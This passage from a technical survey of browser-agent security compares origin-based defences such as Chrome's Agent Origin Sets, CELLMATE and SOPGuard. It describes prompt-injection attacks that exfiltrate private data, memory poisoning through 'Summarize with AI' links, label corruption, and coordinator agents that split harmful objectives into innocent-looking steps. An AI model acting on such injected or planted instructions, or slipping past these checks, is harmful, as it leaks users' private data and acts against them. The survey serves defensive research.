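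A real attacker would probably be less successful than the researchers, who ran the tasks beforehand to see which pages the agents visited and then put their links on those pages. The main scores also exclude cases where the agents revealed no usable series of choices. The tests used research and coding agents, whose private data consisted of the user's questions and conversations. *AgentTell* is better evidence that agents carry data from one website to another, because its agents read the private fact on a different site.

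Other studies consider observers who can watch the user's network traffic, such as internet providers. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) infers the user's request and personal traits mainly from the sequence of domains an agent visits. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) identifies which specialised agent someone is using from patterns in encrypted traffic. Use of a medical diagnosis agent, for example, suggests that the user is a doctor. Liang and colleagues tested both methods. The domain method scored an F1 of 0.73 on the Stack Exchange questions but 0.08 on the conversations. The traffic method was right 43 percent of the time on the questions and 16 percent on the conversations. Separating an agent's data by origin would do little against such observers, because they can see traffic to every site.

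There appears to be no published study of agents leaking data through shared caches, frame counts, browser error messages or browser-wide limits.

### What labels can and cannot do

Origin labels are most useful against explicit flows. If the user's delivery address carries the shop's label, software can stop the agent from sending it to the recipe site in a form, a web address or a search. But the label has to survive when the model rephrases the data. A system can keep private values outside the model and give it only placeholders, or it can label everything the model writes with every origin in the model's context.

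Implicit flows are harder to track. In an ordinary program, an analyst can find the instructions that depend on a private value and label their results accordingly. A language model has no such instructions to inspect, so it is safest to assume that everything the agent does after reading private data depends on that data. COWL, the browser prototype from 2014, was designed on a similar assumption about scripts.

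Trail of Bits proposes a strict rule of this kind for agents. Once the chat contains a page from one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin. If the chat contains pages from several, the agent may send no requests, because nobody can tell which pages influenced the model. The rule would prevent the leaks in *AgentTell*, since an agent that had read the union's membership list could not open the event's website. But it would also prevent the agent from registering the user for the event in the same chat.

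A more permissive system that checked the data in a request, but not the reasons for making it, would let implicit flows through. Liang and colleagues tested their attack against Fides, an information-flow control system for AI agents, and the attack's F1 scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.03. Three other defences, which separate untrusted text, filter what passes through the agent's tools or check actions against the user's task, did no better. These results don't prove that labels can't stop such attacks, since the researchers had to adapt Fides to their tests. A policy that blocked every request influenced by private data would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the agent from researching the user's question.

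Giving the agent less private data to carry would reduce implicit flows without blocking its later requests. In *AgentTell*, the average leakage score was 70.7 when the earlier task required the private fact and 32.0 when it didn't. The agents wrote the fact in their notes in 93.3 percent of sessions where the task required it and 25.5 percent of sessions where it didn't. Once the fact was in the notes, they leaked it more than 80 percent of the time in both cases. Removing private facts that the next task doesn't need should therefore help, but some tasks do need private facts.

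Liang and colleagues propose hiding the agent's choice among unnecessary requests. Their software downloads every page linked from an external page, and the agent chooses privately among the saved copies. When the agent needs something else, the software requests it along with randomly chosen pages. This reduced the attack's F1 on the Stack Exchange questions from 0.89 to 0.39, but the agent downloaded more than four times as many pages and took about 1.3 times as long. The method suits pages that an agent only has to read, since an agent can't register someone for an event through every organisation on the list to hide which one they belong to.

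## Can an agent's authority be limited by origin?

Most of the attacks described so far need an agent that can visit any website with the user's logins. Several designs restrict the logins, the destinations or the individual actions. They also differ in how they decide what a task needs. A rule in ordinary code gives the same result whatever the agent has just read, while a model can adapt the limits to each task but can also make mistakes. The designs below are ordered roughly from strictest to loosest, though the last one also restricts actions within a site.

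### A browser without the user's logins

An agent that works only in a separate browser profile can't use the logins in the user's own profile, because each profile has its own cookies, history and stored data. If the agent visits the user's bank, its request carries no login cookie, and the bank returns its public front page. Ordinary code, rather than a model, enforces this separation, so even an attacker who fully controls the agent can't use the sessions in the user's own profile.

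Brave and OpenAI have both offered ways to keep an agent separate from the user's existing logins. Brave built this separation into an experimental agent it opened to testers in December 2025, which works in its own profile, apart from the user's normal cookies and logins. OpenAI's Atlas let users choose to start the agent logged out, in which case it used none of their existing cookies unless they approved a login.

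A separate browser keeps private pages out of the chat (CTX_IN in the Trail of Bits classification). It also stops a hostile page from switching the user's own browser to an attacker's account or filling its history with illegal sites (REV_CTX_IN). A hostile page can still put false information into the agent's answer (INJECTION) and make the agent send out whatever the user has typed in the chat (CTX_OUT). A profile on the user's computer can also reach devices on the home or office network, some of which trust anyone on that network.

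The protection weakens once the user logs in to a site. If the user signs in to the shop in the agent's profile, the shop's cookie stays there, and any page the agent reads later may contain an injection meant to exploit it. ChatGPT's server-hosted browser now keeps logins between sessions, so someone who signs in to one more service each week gradually recreates the problem. Clearing the profile after every task would prevent this, but the user would have to log in each time.

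### One origin per conversation

Under Trail of Bits' rule for requests, the browser records the origin of every page and attachment that enters the chat. Each file counts as an origin of its own. If *O* is the set of recorded origins, the permitted destinations *D*(*O*) are:

| Origins in the chat | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|
| None | *D*(*O*) = any origin |
| One | *D*(*O*) = *O* |
| Two or more | *D*(*O*) = ∅ |

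This rule only requires the browser to count and compare origins, so it leaves no security decision to a model. It would have blocked the leaks in SOPBench, where the agent visited a private page and then a hostile one, because an agent with the private page in its context could not have opened the hostile page. If the agent opens the hostile page first, it can then contact only the attacker's site. It has no private pages to send there, although the user's request might contain something private, such as a home address.

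The rule still permits some useful work with several origins. A user can attach two tabs and ask the agent to compare them, since the answer goes to the user and needs no request to a website. But the agent can't then act on either tab.

Web search is harder to accommodate. Search results contain text from many websites and queries can leak data, so Trail of Bits recommends treating search as a tool with multiple origins that the agent may use only when the chat contains no content from any origin. Once the results arrive, the chat contains content from several origins, so the agent can summarise the results but can't open any of the pages.

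The proposal also doesn't specify how to count frames. If a frame counts as a separate origin, a recipe page with a third-party advert already contains two origins, and the agent can't follow a link to the second page of the recipe. If it doesn't, the advert can steer the agent anywhere within the recipe site. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a direction for research and reports no implementation or test, so its effect on ordinary tasks is unknown, though probably large.

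### Fixed lists of domains

A company that uses an agent for one job can list the domains the agent needs in advance. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) gives the example of an agent that extracts customer data and updates Salesforce. Software around the agent would allow network access only to the customer database and Salesforce. Vardanyan, who founded the browser-agent company FillApp, argues that developers should build many specialised agents like this instead of one general agent with access to email, banking and documents.

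A person writes the list, and code enforces it. The model still controls everything the agent does on the listed domains.

The list's effectiveness depends on where the software enforces it. Meng, Feng and colleagues, whose own design appears below, tried to keep an agent built on browser-use away from one website by blocking its "navigate" tool from going there. The agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Restricting one tool can fail even without a clever attack, because there are many ways to reach the same page in a browser. Software that checks the network request doesn't have this weakness.

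Vardanyan writes that a list of approved domains stops an agent from sending data to third-party servers regardless of injected instructions. This claim is too strong, since Trail of Bits' DNS leak used an approved domain. An attacker may also have an account on an approved site. One of Vardanyan's examples is a research agent limited to LinkedIn and public search, but anyone can post on LinkedIn, and search queries can carry data out. Vardanyan doesn't measure how well the lists work.

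A list of allowed sites is still an attractive defence for a fixed business process, since the work seldom requires a new site and an administrator can review the list once. It suits a general assistant much less well, because a user may want help with a recipe in the morning and a train ticket in the afternoon. A permanent list that covered such varied tasks would soon include most of the sites the user visits.

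### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's Agent Origin Sets design draws up a new list of permitted origins for each task. Parker describes it in the December 2025 post that introduced Google's defences for agents in Chrome. The design divides the list into read-only origins, where the agent can read content, and read-writable origins, where it can also click and type.

The planner, the model that chooses the agent's next action, reads web pages, so an injection may mislead it. It can propose a new origin but can't add it. A separate gating function checks whether the origin is relevant to the task, and Google doesn't show this function any web content. The check for a new page uses a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a model that compares the agent's proposed actions with the user's goal. If a page moves to another origin by itself, the same critic checks the new origin.

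Code enforces the sets once the gate has approved them. Chrome can withhold any content, including frames, that comes from an unreadable origin, so that it never reaches the model. On the recipe page, the user would see an advert from an unrelated origin but the agent would not. This protects the user even from an injection the model would have followed. The design also covers tools that don't use web pages, by dividing their calls into reads and writes and checking whether each is appropriate.

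The user can share additional pages with the agent. The planner may use a shared page as context, but it still needs the gate's approval to add an origin. Chrome also checks a fixed list of sites, such as banks and those with medical information, and asks the user before the agent visits one.

A model, the gate, decides which origins a task needs, and code in the browser restricts the agent to them. This is looser than a fixed list because the gate can mistakenly admit an origin the task doesn't need, even if the browser enforces its decisions correctly. However, an attacker would have to influence the gate, which never reads the attacker's page, and that should be considerably harder than influencing the planner.

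Parker reports that Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks. It left out the read-only set, which would have hidden unrelated frames. This fits the results of Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who found a few weeks later that Gemini in Chrome read frames from other origins.

### The recipe and the shop

The table shows the recipe task under three of the designs, assuming that the user is logged in to the shop and to email in their normal browser and that an attacker has placed an injection on the recipe page.

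| Step | Separate profile | Trail of Bits' rule | Agent Origin Sets, full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the recipe | Works | Works | Works |
| Read an advert in a frame | The agent sees it | The agent sees it | Chrome hides it if unrelated |
| Open the shop | Works, but logged out | Blocked | Works if the gate approves |
| Add chickpeas to the basket | Uses an anonymous basket | Blocked | Uses the user's basket |
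| Open the user's email | The agent gets a login page | Blocked | Blocked unless the gate approves |
| Write the delivery address on the recipe site | The agent never saw the address | The agent never saw the address | Blocked if the recipe site is read-only |

In the separate profile, the agent finishes the job, but the basket belongs to that profile. The user has to check out there or log in to the shop. Logging in brings back the risk that the recipe site obtains the delivery address, but the email account remains inaccessible.

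Trail of Bits' rule prevents every attack in the table, but it also stops the agent from completing the task. The user can get around the rule by copying the ingredients into a new chat, where the agent is allowed to open the shop because the chat contains no origin yet. But the pasted text might still contain an injection, and the rule wouldn't record where the text came from.

Agent Origin Sets is the only one of the three that completes the task as the user wanted. Its success depends on keeping the recipe site read-only, which may be difficult because Google's design counts clicking as writing. If the agent has to dismiss a cookie notice or press "show full recipe", the recipe site must be added to the read-writable set. An attacker could then use an injection to try to make the agent type the delivery address into a comment.

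The request also makes relevance easy to judge, because it mentions both sites. If the user instead asked the agent to buy everything on a list that a friend had emailed, the email account would be relevant, so the agent would have permission to read it and to type in the shop.

### How many flows remain

A simple count shows how much an origin set restricts an agent. Suppose that the agent can read *R* origins and write to *W* of them. Data can pass from any readable origin to any writable origin other than itself, so the number of ordered cross-origin flows is

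*F* = *W* × (*R* − 1).

An agent that can read five origins and write to two of them has 2 × 4 = 8 possible flows between origins. An agent that can read and write to 50 origins has 50 × 49 = 2,450. These numbers are illustrative and weren't measured on any product.

Under the formula, write permission generally adds more flows than read permission. Starting from five readable and two writable origins, adding another read-only origin creates two new flows, while making one of the existing read-only origins writable creates four. If all five are writable, there are 20 flows. In the recipe task, the ideal sets contain two readable origins and one writable one, so the only flow is from the recipe to the shop. A click on the cookie notice adds a second flow, the one that could expose the address.

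Some business tasks will need large writable sets. Berschadski (2026) suggests in *Future Mode Part 2* that a finance team could have an agent log in to several billing platforms and retrieve invoices. Logging in requires typing and clicking, so each platform would probably be writable. With ten platforms and no other sites, the agent would have 90 possible flows between accounts that all contain financial data.

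The count doesn't measure risk, because it gives the flow from a recipe to a shop the same weight as the flow from an email account to a public forum. It also leaves out implicit flows, which can reach even read-only origins, and flows within one origin. For example, no origin set would prevent an attack that Zverev and colleagues describe, in which a direct message tells an agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into a public profile on the same social network.

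Even the single permitted flow can be harmful. The recipe site is allowed to send text to the shop through the agent, and that text could name an expensive item that isn't in the recipe. An origin set only determines where data can go. SOPGuard, by Wang and colleagues, takes the different approach of attaching origin labels to the data, which can complement an origin set.

### What Google has published since

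The part of the agent that runs inside Chrome belongs to the open-source Chromium project, so outsiders can read how it enforces limits on origins. In the code from Chromium (2025), as it stood in June 2026, the browser makes these checks when a page in the agent's tab is about to change:

1. If an organisation's administrator has explicitly allowed or blocked the destination, the browser follows that decision.
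2. Otherwise, the browser consults safety lists that can allow or block particular moves from one address to another.
3. If neither applies and the destination has the same origin as the current page, the browser lets the agent continue.
4. If the origin is different, the browser checks whether the site is sensitive. By default, it asks the user about a sensitive site unless the user has already approved that origin.
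5. If the site isn't sensitive and the task already has permission for its origin, the agent can continue.
6. If the origin is new, the result depends on a setting.

Under the published defaults, that setting lets the agent through. Chromium's settings file turns on the general checks for moves between origins but turns off confirmation of new origins. If Google turns confirmation on, the browser can ask either the user or a Google server. According to Chromium's notes beside the settings, the browser also has a trial mode in which it asks the server, records the answer and continues even if the answer is no. Companies often run a new restriction this way first to see how much it would break.

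On their own, these defaults would give a hijacked agent access to any site that wasn't blocked or sensitive, which is far less restrictive than Parker's full design. Chrome may behave differently in practice, because Google can change such settings remotely for some or all users, and the server may have checked an origin before it tells Chrome to go there. The task data in Chromium has a place for newly approved writable origins, and another default lets the agent's requested actions add origins to the permitted set. That default is reasonable if a trustworthy gate on the server has already vetted the actions, but otherwise it leaves the agent almost unrestricted.

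Other details in the code are more reassuring. Each task has its own set of permitted origins, so approving a shop for one task doesn't automatically approve it for an unrelated one. Chrome also rechecks the current page before actions that depend on it, and the action fails if the tab has moved to a different origin while the check was running. This prevents a page from passing the check and then sending the tab to another origin before the agent clicks.

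The navigation checks apply to whole pages, not to each request a page's scripts make. If the agent types an address into a permitted page, that page can forward the address to any server that accepts it. Data written to an origin therefore leaves the agent's control, and the set can't limit what the site's owner does with it.

Chromium's code can also hide frames in screenshots. The listed default hides only frames from other sites, so a frame from `ads.example.com` would remain visible on `www.example.com` even though the two have different origins. But the screenshot method that has this option was off by default. Google may hide frames in some other way, for instance in the text version of a page.

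By August, Google was describing the limit as part of Chrome's security for businesses. Berschadski writes that Chrome restricts an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". She or he also describes controls that let administrators block transfers of sensitive data and apply an employee's access limits to that employee's agent. Berschadski doesn't explain how Chrome judges relevance or say whether the read-only set has been released.

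That omission is the main criticism of Agent Origin Sets. The security of the design depends on the gate, and outsiders can't examine the gate's instructions or learn how often it admits an unnecessary origin. Google's announcements don't include this information, and neither does Chromium's guide to the agent's code, which covers the main components and how to switch the agent off. Google has not published a direct reply, but Parker argues that browser code gives researchers something they can audit, and Google offers up to $20,000 for a demonstrated breach of the agent's security boundaries. Both points have some merit, since researchers can check whether Chrome obeys an origin set and can attack the gate from outside. But users can't learn from individual breaches how common failures are, and Google could publish an error rate without helping attackers.

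There appears to be no published case of a web page causing Chrome's gate to admit an unrelated origin. The reported attacks came from browser extensions. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini's camera, mic, and file access* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed by Google in January, that let an extension with few permissions insert code into Chrome's Gemini panel and gain the panel's powers. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reports that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. These attacks show that an attacker may be able to bypass the gate, but they require the user to install a hostile extension, so they aren't evidence that origin sets fail against web pages.

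### Checking actions as well as origins

If an origin set lets the agent write to a shop, the agent can both fill the basket and place the order, unless another check stops it. For this reason, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) consider read-only and read-write permissions too coarse. The system they present in *CELLMATE* restricts individual actions within a site.

Limiting an agent's authority by restricting its clicks would be difficult, because a click at one position on the screen might open an email on one page and delete it on another. But most actions that matter eventually send a request to the website's server, and the request has a more stable meaning than a click. CELLMATE, a Chrome extension, intercepts these requests and compares them with a policy.

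The extension needs a map of each site that shows what each request does. Meng and colleagues call this an agent sitemap and expect the site's developers to write it. In their example for Amazon, one kind of request means "view cart", another means "update cart" and a third means "place order". The developers, or someone else the user trusts, also write policies that allow an action, forbid it or allow it only under a condition, such as a maximum price.

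For each task, a model reads the user's request, predicts which domains the agent needs, and chooses the smallest sufficient set of policies for each domain. The model receives only the request and the prepared policies, so text on a web page can't influence it. Once the user confirms the choice, code enforces it for the rest of the task. In the recipe example, CELLMATE could let the agent update the basket but not place an order. If the user doesn't specify a site, as in "purchase a coffee maker", CELLMATE grants no access.

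An agent allowed to spend up to $50 per purchase could still buy two $49 baskets, so CELLMATE can also count purchases. The total on the page might be out of date when the agent presses the buy button, so CELLMATE makes the agent wait until its previous action has taken effect.

Meng and colleagues first tested whether models choose the right policies. They wrote 209 tasks for shopping, travel and software-development sites, and two researchers labelled the smallest set of policies each task required. GPT-5.1 matched the labels on 201 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 204 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 207. The models sometimes granted too much authority and sometimes too little, and one confused a wish list with a shopping basket. They did worse when they also had to extract details such as a price limit, getting between 26 and 31 of 32 shopping tasks right.

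Meng and colleagues then tested enforcement on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue and to upvote it. They had found that the injections in WASP, an existing benchmark, seldom succeeded against current models, so they wrote scripts that pursued the attackers' goals directly, as if the injections had succeeded. These goals included deleting projects, stealing access tokens and giving an attacker access to the account. CELLMATE blocked all 12 scripts.

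This result shows that the enforcement code works, but it doesn't give a general success rate. Each attack needed an action that the policy prohibited, so a correct implementation should have blocked all of them. An attack that used a permitted action, such as posting a private detail in a comment on a GitLab issue, would have succeeded because CELLMATE doesn't inspect the comment or track where its text came from. It also can't yet interpret WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

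CELLMATE added a modest delay. Eleven page loads took 13.93 seconds without it and between 14.94 and 16.02 seconds with it, depending on the size of the sitemap. Most users wouldn't notice this increase of 7.25 to 15 percent, because an agent usually spends much longer waiting for its model.

Getting websites to take part will be a bigger obstacle. Meng and colleagues wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 functions, and someone would have to update it whenever the site changed in a relevant way. If developers forget to list an action, CELLMATE gives no more protection against it than the browser already did. Meng and colleagues argue that developers already maintain similar files, including security headers and permissions for outside applications. The history of CORS suggests that many would maintain sitemaps carelessly, although a careless sitemap would usually leave the user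 no worse off than having none.

A permission manifest requires less of the browser. It is a file in which a website's owner lists what agents may do there, much as a `robots.txt` file lists pages that search engines should not crawl. A well-behaved agent could read the manifest and avoid placing orders on a site that forbids it, but a hijacked agent could ignore it. The manifest would therefore contain an attack only if the browser enforced it, as CELLMATE enforces its policies. Owners and users may also want different things from a manifest. For example, a shop might forbid agents from comparing its prices, which would protect its profits without making the user more secure.

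## Can an agent's memory be divided by origin?

An origin set limits where an agent can go, but whatever the agent has already read stays in its context and may enter its memory. Browsers had a similar problem with stored data and dealt with it largely by dividing storage by site. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide an agent's context and memory, but this is much harder with a language model.

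### How browsers divided their storage

For years, each browser kept one cache for the whole web. If a news site and a shop both embedded an image from `ads.example`, the browser downloaded it once and reused the copy. This saved time but allowed cache-timing attacks like the one Felten and Schneider described in 2000. Cookies leaked information more directly, because a frame from that domain received the same cookie on both sites, and the owner of `ads.example` could link the two visits.

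Browser makers responded by adding the top-level site, the one in the address bar, to the key under which the browser files each item. In simplified form, the image's address alone became a pair:

key = (top-level site, address of the image).

The shop's copy and the news site's copy are now separate entries, and neither reveals anything about the other. Safari partitioned its cache this way in 2013, Chrome in 2020 and Firefox in 2021. Browser makers later partitioned other data that embedded frames save. Firefox also partitions most third-party cookies, while Chrome does so only if a website opts in. Some embedded logins need their unpartitioned cookie to work, so browsers also let a frame request it.

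Partitioning works because the browser retrieves stored items one at a time and can identify the site requesting each one. Entries stored under other sites don't affect the result.

### Why a context is harder to divide

A language model processes its whole context at once. Zverev and colleagues therefore assign the label of the entire context to every action the model proposes and all text it writes. Marking each paragraph with its origin wouldn't solve the problem, because the model can still combine paragraphs from different origins.

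A developer can keep material from different origins in separate contexts, assume that each output depends on everything in the model's context, or try to work out which material influenced the output.

### A separate context for each origin

In the recipe example, one agent could read the recipe site while another, with its own context, used the shop. A coordinating agent would pass the ingredient list from the first to the second.

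No published browsing agent appears to create a separate context for each origin, but other agents already use separate contexts. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes the subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each has its own context window, instructions and restricted set of tools. Developers can divide work among subagents by function, such as analysis and execution, or by level, such as planning and implementation. The main purpose of this division is to make better use of limited context.

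This separation can be strict. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes experiments in which a coordinator calls specialist agents and the software creates a fresh context for each call. Apart from its standing instructions, the specialist sees only the text the coordinator sends, so it can't see the user's original task, the coordinator's reasoning or another specialist's output unless the coordinator includes them.

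An injection on the recipe site would therefore reach an agent that has never seen the delivery address. But the coordinator may read reports from both agents, and those reports can contain injected text. Content from the two sites would then share a context in the coordinator instead of in a single browsing agent.

SPIDES, the system that Zverev and colleagues propose, reduces this risk by replacing text with a numbered variable, so that the main agent doesn't see the text. If the text needs processing, a separate model with no tools reads it and stores the answer as another variable. The main agent could then enter "variable 2" in the shop's search box, and the software would substitute "chickpeas". This method suits copying and summarising. If the main agent has to read the text to decide what to do next, it can ask the software to reveal it, but the whole context then takes on the text's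 label.

Narrow contexts can also make misuse harder to notice. When *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* gave coordinators harmful objectives, the coordinators tended to break these into narrow instructions. A specialist that sees one innocent-looking step is unlikely to recognise the harmful task. Similarly, a shopping agent that receives only an instruction to change the delivery address couldn't check whether the user had asked for this.

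### Union labels and inferred labels

If everything stays in one context, software can label each output with all the origins in view. Suppose the agent has read pages *w*₁ to *wₙ*. The union label of a new piece of text *d′* is

*o*(*d′*) = *o*(*w*₁) ∪ … ∪ *o*(*wₙ*).

This label includes every origin that influenced the text, but once the context contains two origins, a check for matching origins flags everything the agent types. For example, if a bank page the agent visited in the morning was still in the context that afternoon, the user would get a warning when the agent corrected a spelling mistake in a forum post.

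The alternative is to include only the origins of the material the agent used. If *J* is the set of those pages, the label becomes the union over *J* alone:

*o*(*d′*) = ⋃<sub>*j* ∈ *J*</sub> *o*(*w<sub>j</sub>*).

The difficulty is finding *J*. To measure how well a system does this, Wang and colleagues use the Jaccard coefficient, which compares the correct set of origins *O* with the assigned set *O′*:

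JC(*O*, *O′*) = |*O* ∩ *O′*| / |*O* ∪ *O′*|.

A perfect label scores 1. If the agent has read ten origins and a sentence came from one of them, the union label lists all ten, only one of which is correct, and scores 1/10. If the sentence drew on five of the ten, the union label scores 1/2.

### How SOPGuard works

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, infers labels by asking the model where its text came from. It works as follows:

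1. SOPGuard keeps a label database alongside the agent's normal history. Each entry contains an identifier, a piece of data, its origins, and the identifiers of any earlier entries from which the agent derived it.
2. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores what it read and adds the page's origin as a label.
3. Each time the agent produces a response, SOPGuard asks the model which new data the response contains and which earlier entries that data depends on. The new data inherits the origins of those entries.
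4. When the agent is about to type into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text in the database. If it finds no match, it asks the model to identify the sources. It then compares the text's origins with the page's origin.
5. If any origin differs, SOPGuard pauses the agent and shows the user a pop-up that names the origins. The agent types the text only if the user approves.

Inheritance is necessary because agents often produce data that no page contained. If an agent reads a list of prices and calculates the average, the average should carry the price page's label. Without inheritance, it would have no label and would pass the check.

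In the recipe example, the pop-up would appear both when the agent sends the ingredients to the shop and when it sends the delivery address to the recipe site. SOPGuard relies on the user to see that only the address is a leak. The check also runs only when the agent writes text, so it would miss the leaks through clicks in *AgentTell*.

### How reliable the inferred labels are

To test the labels, Wang and colleagues had the agent read pages from two to ten origins and then gave it three successive requests. Each request produced a new result, which later requests could build on. Human annotators determined the correct origins. The test used 100 cases for each number of origins. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged a Jaccard score of at least 0.955 for every number of origins, and o3 scored 1.000 with two, four and six. GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins.

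These scores are far better than the union label's, but the Jaccard coefficient treats a missing origin much like an unnecessary one, and a missing origin is much worse for security. Suppose the agent combines text from the shop and the user's email and is about to post it as a review on the shop's site. If the model omits the email account, the label scores 1/2 and the user gets no warning before the email text leaks. If the model adds the recipe site, the label scores 2/3 and the user still gets a warning. As Wang and colleagues point out, some omissions are harmless, because one remaining foreign origin is enough to trigger the pop-up. The average score doesn't show how many errors were dangerous.

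SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to 0.00, both with and without injections. But Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it. The result therefore shows that SOPGuard stopped the agent from leaking data without approval, but not that users would respond correctly to the pop-ups asking for it. It is also unclear how SOPGuard caught leaks from embedded frames, since the implementation section describes labelling everything the agent reads with the current page's origin.

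Tasks took between 2.07 and 5.79 percent longer, and the agent's scores on four sets of ordinary tasks didn't differ significantly. The additional model calls also make the agent more expensive to run.

Because the model infers the labels, an attacker can try to corrupt them. Wang and colleagues tested injections designed both to make the agent leak data and to make the model name the hostile page as the data's only source. If both succeeded, the origins would match and SOPGuard would allow the write. In 100 sampled cases, hand-written attacks of this kind barely increased the violation rate. Attacks refined by software increased it slightly but needed many more attempts. The effect was small partly because SOPGuard often finds the text in its database and doesn't need the model to infer its origin.

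In those tests, the hostile page was always the destination. In the recipe example, the agent reads the hostile page first, so its text is already in the label database, which SOPGuard shows to the model whenever it infers a label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks could target these earlier inferences. Google's gate for Agent Origin Sets avoids such manipulation by never reading web content, but a model can't trace text to its sources without reading them.

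Wang and colleagues also warn that SOPGuard may not work with weaker models, which make more labelling mistakes. In separate tests by Zverev and colleagues, more than half of the attacks got past SOPGuard, partly because it doesn't check flows within an origin.

### Secrets and authority in long-term memory

Labels on an agent's context don't help with a later task if the agent's memory doesn't keep the labels. Tests can miss this problem. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that many benchmarks reset the context between tasks, which removes evidence of leaks between sessions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's audit found that some products brought up material from earlier pages.

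A stored item can do harm if it reveals a secret or is given authority it shouldn't have, and a single "trusted" or "untrusted" label can't cover both cases. For example, the delivery address from the shop is accurate, but the agent should keep it from other sites because it is private. The agent also shouldn't rely elsewhere on a telephone number from a phishing page, which is public but false.

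SPIDES therefore gives each item two labels, one for its integrity and one for who may read it. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the permitted readers of two items, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are their levels of authority, a summary of both should have

*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ and *A* = min(*A*₁, *A*₂).

When an agent summarises two items, only someone allowed to read both may read the summary, and the summary has no more authority than the less reliable item. Most published defences for long-term memory deal with authority and barely address secrets.

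### How summaries lose their sources

Agents seldom keep whole pages. A model usually summarizes them, either to save a memory for later or to shorten a conversation that has nearly filled the context (called compaction). The summary may include a claim without its source.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give an example in which a web page suggests resuming a certain workflow and the agent's memory later describes that workflow as the user's own. They asked several open models to write memories without tracking sources. With one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, 99 percent of the memories in one set of attacks presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar. Only 8.3 percent of the attacks led to an unauthorised action in the next task. A low success rate can therefore hide memories that have lost their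 source and might cause harm later.

Current products also lose track of where text came from. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each time, the software inserted the model's summary into the conversation as a user message. Both are coding agents, but if a browsing agent compacted its history this way, any web page text in the summary would be labeled as the user's.

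This matters most for defences that derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. Fei and colleagues tested one such defence, Progent. In their test, the user states the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from an attacker and lists a different account number, but contains no instruction to the agent. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the user's own words never allowed a payment to the attacker's account, but permissions based on the compacted summary allowed it in 91 percent of cases when GPT-4o wrote them and in 59 percent when GPT-5.5 did.

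More careful summaries would solve only part of the problem. When summaries kept the attacker's details from an injected instruction, the newer models that Fei and colleagues tested flagged those details in 219 of 220 cases. But the models rarely flagged a false account number that looked like ordinary data. In a live test with such a number, permissions based on Claude Code's summaries allowed payment to the wrong account in four of five sessions.

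Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that sees text without a record of who wrote it. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that the system accepts a value from a legitimate document and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 when legitimate and forged documents look the same and 1 when they can always be told apart. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95 percent of legitimate values, it must also accept at least 85 percent of forged ones. A stronger model can't get around this limit, because the text doesn't contain the information it would need.

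Fei and colleagues therefore give the summary to the agent but not to the program that sets its permissions. That program receives only the user's own messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and copies word for word. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions. An attacker can stop the agent from working but can't choose what it may do. In 40 attacked sessions, seven attacks succeeded when the permissions came from the summary, and none succeeded when they came from the authenticated messages, even though the agent still read the summary.

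The check can't help when the user lets a document supply a detail, for instance by asking the agent to pay whichever account the notice gives. Fei and colleagues also tested it on replayed sessions, not in a working product. OpenAI has made a simpler change. Since October 15, the model that reviews Codex's actions has attributed summaries to the assistant rather than to the user.

### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

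Some attempts to influence an assistant's memory come from ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens an assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and recipe sites. These were attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many of them changed an assistant's memory. It says its own assistant, Copilot, no longer showed several of the previously reported behaviours.

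An older experiment suggests that recommendations are an easy target. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, placed false steps directly in the stored plan of a web agent running GPT-4o. When the steps were related to the user's task, the attack succeeded 94.7 percent of the time on questions of opinion but only 18.7 percent on questions of fact. They also tried to steal personal data from two agents whose instructions warned about injections in web content, and the best attacks still succeeded 46 and 63 percent of the time. These rates don't apply directly to today's products, because the attacker needed a way to write to the agent's stored context and current models are much stronger.

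The summary buttons also show that labelling text by where it arrives can misidentify its source. A pre-filled request appears where the user normally types, so the software would attribute it to the user, who, as in CSRF, never meant to send it. An assistant could avoid this by labelling pre-filled text with the site that supplied the link. Approving a whole site as a trusted source would still be risky. Microsoft warns that the assistant might also trust comments and forum posts that strangers have written there.

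### Tying authority to the source

If a summary can drop its source, software has to record the source where summarizing can't change it. Xu, Hu and Louck lead three projects that take this approach. All three limit the authority of derived memory to that of its least trusted input, but they allow authority to rise again in different ways.

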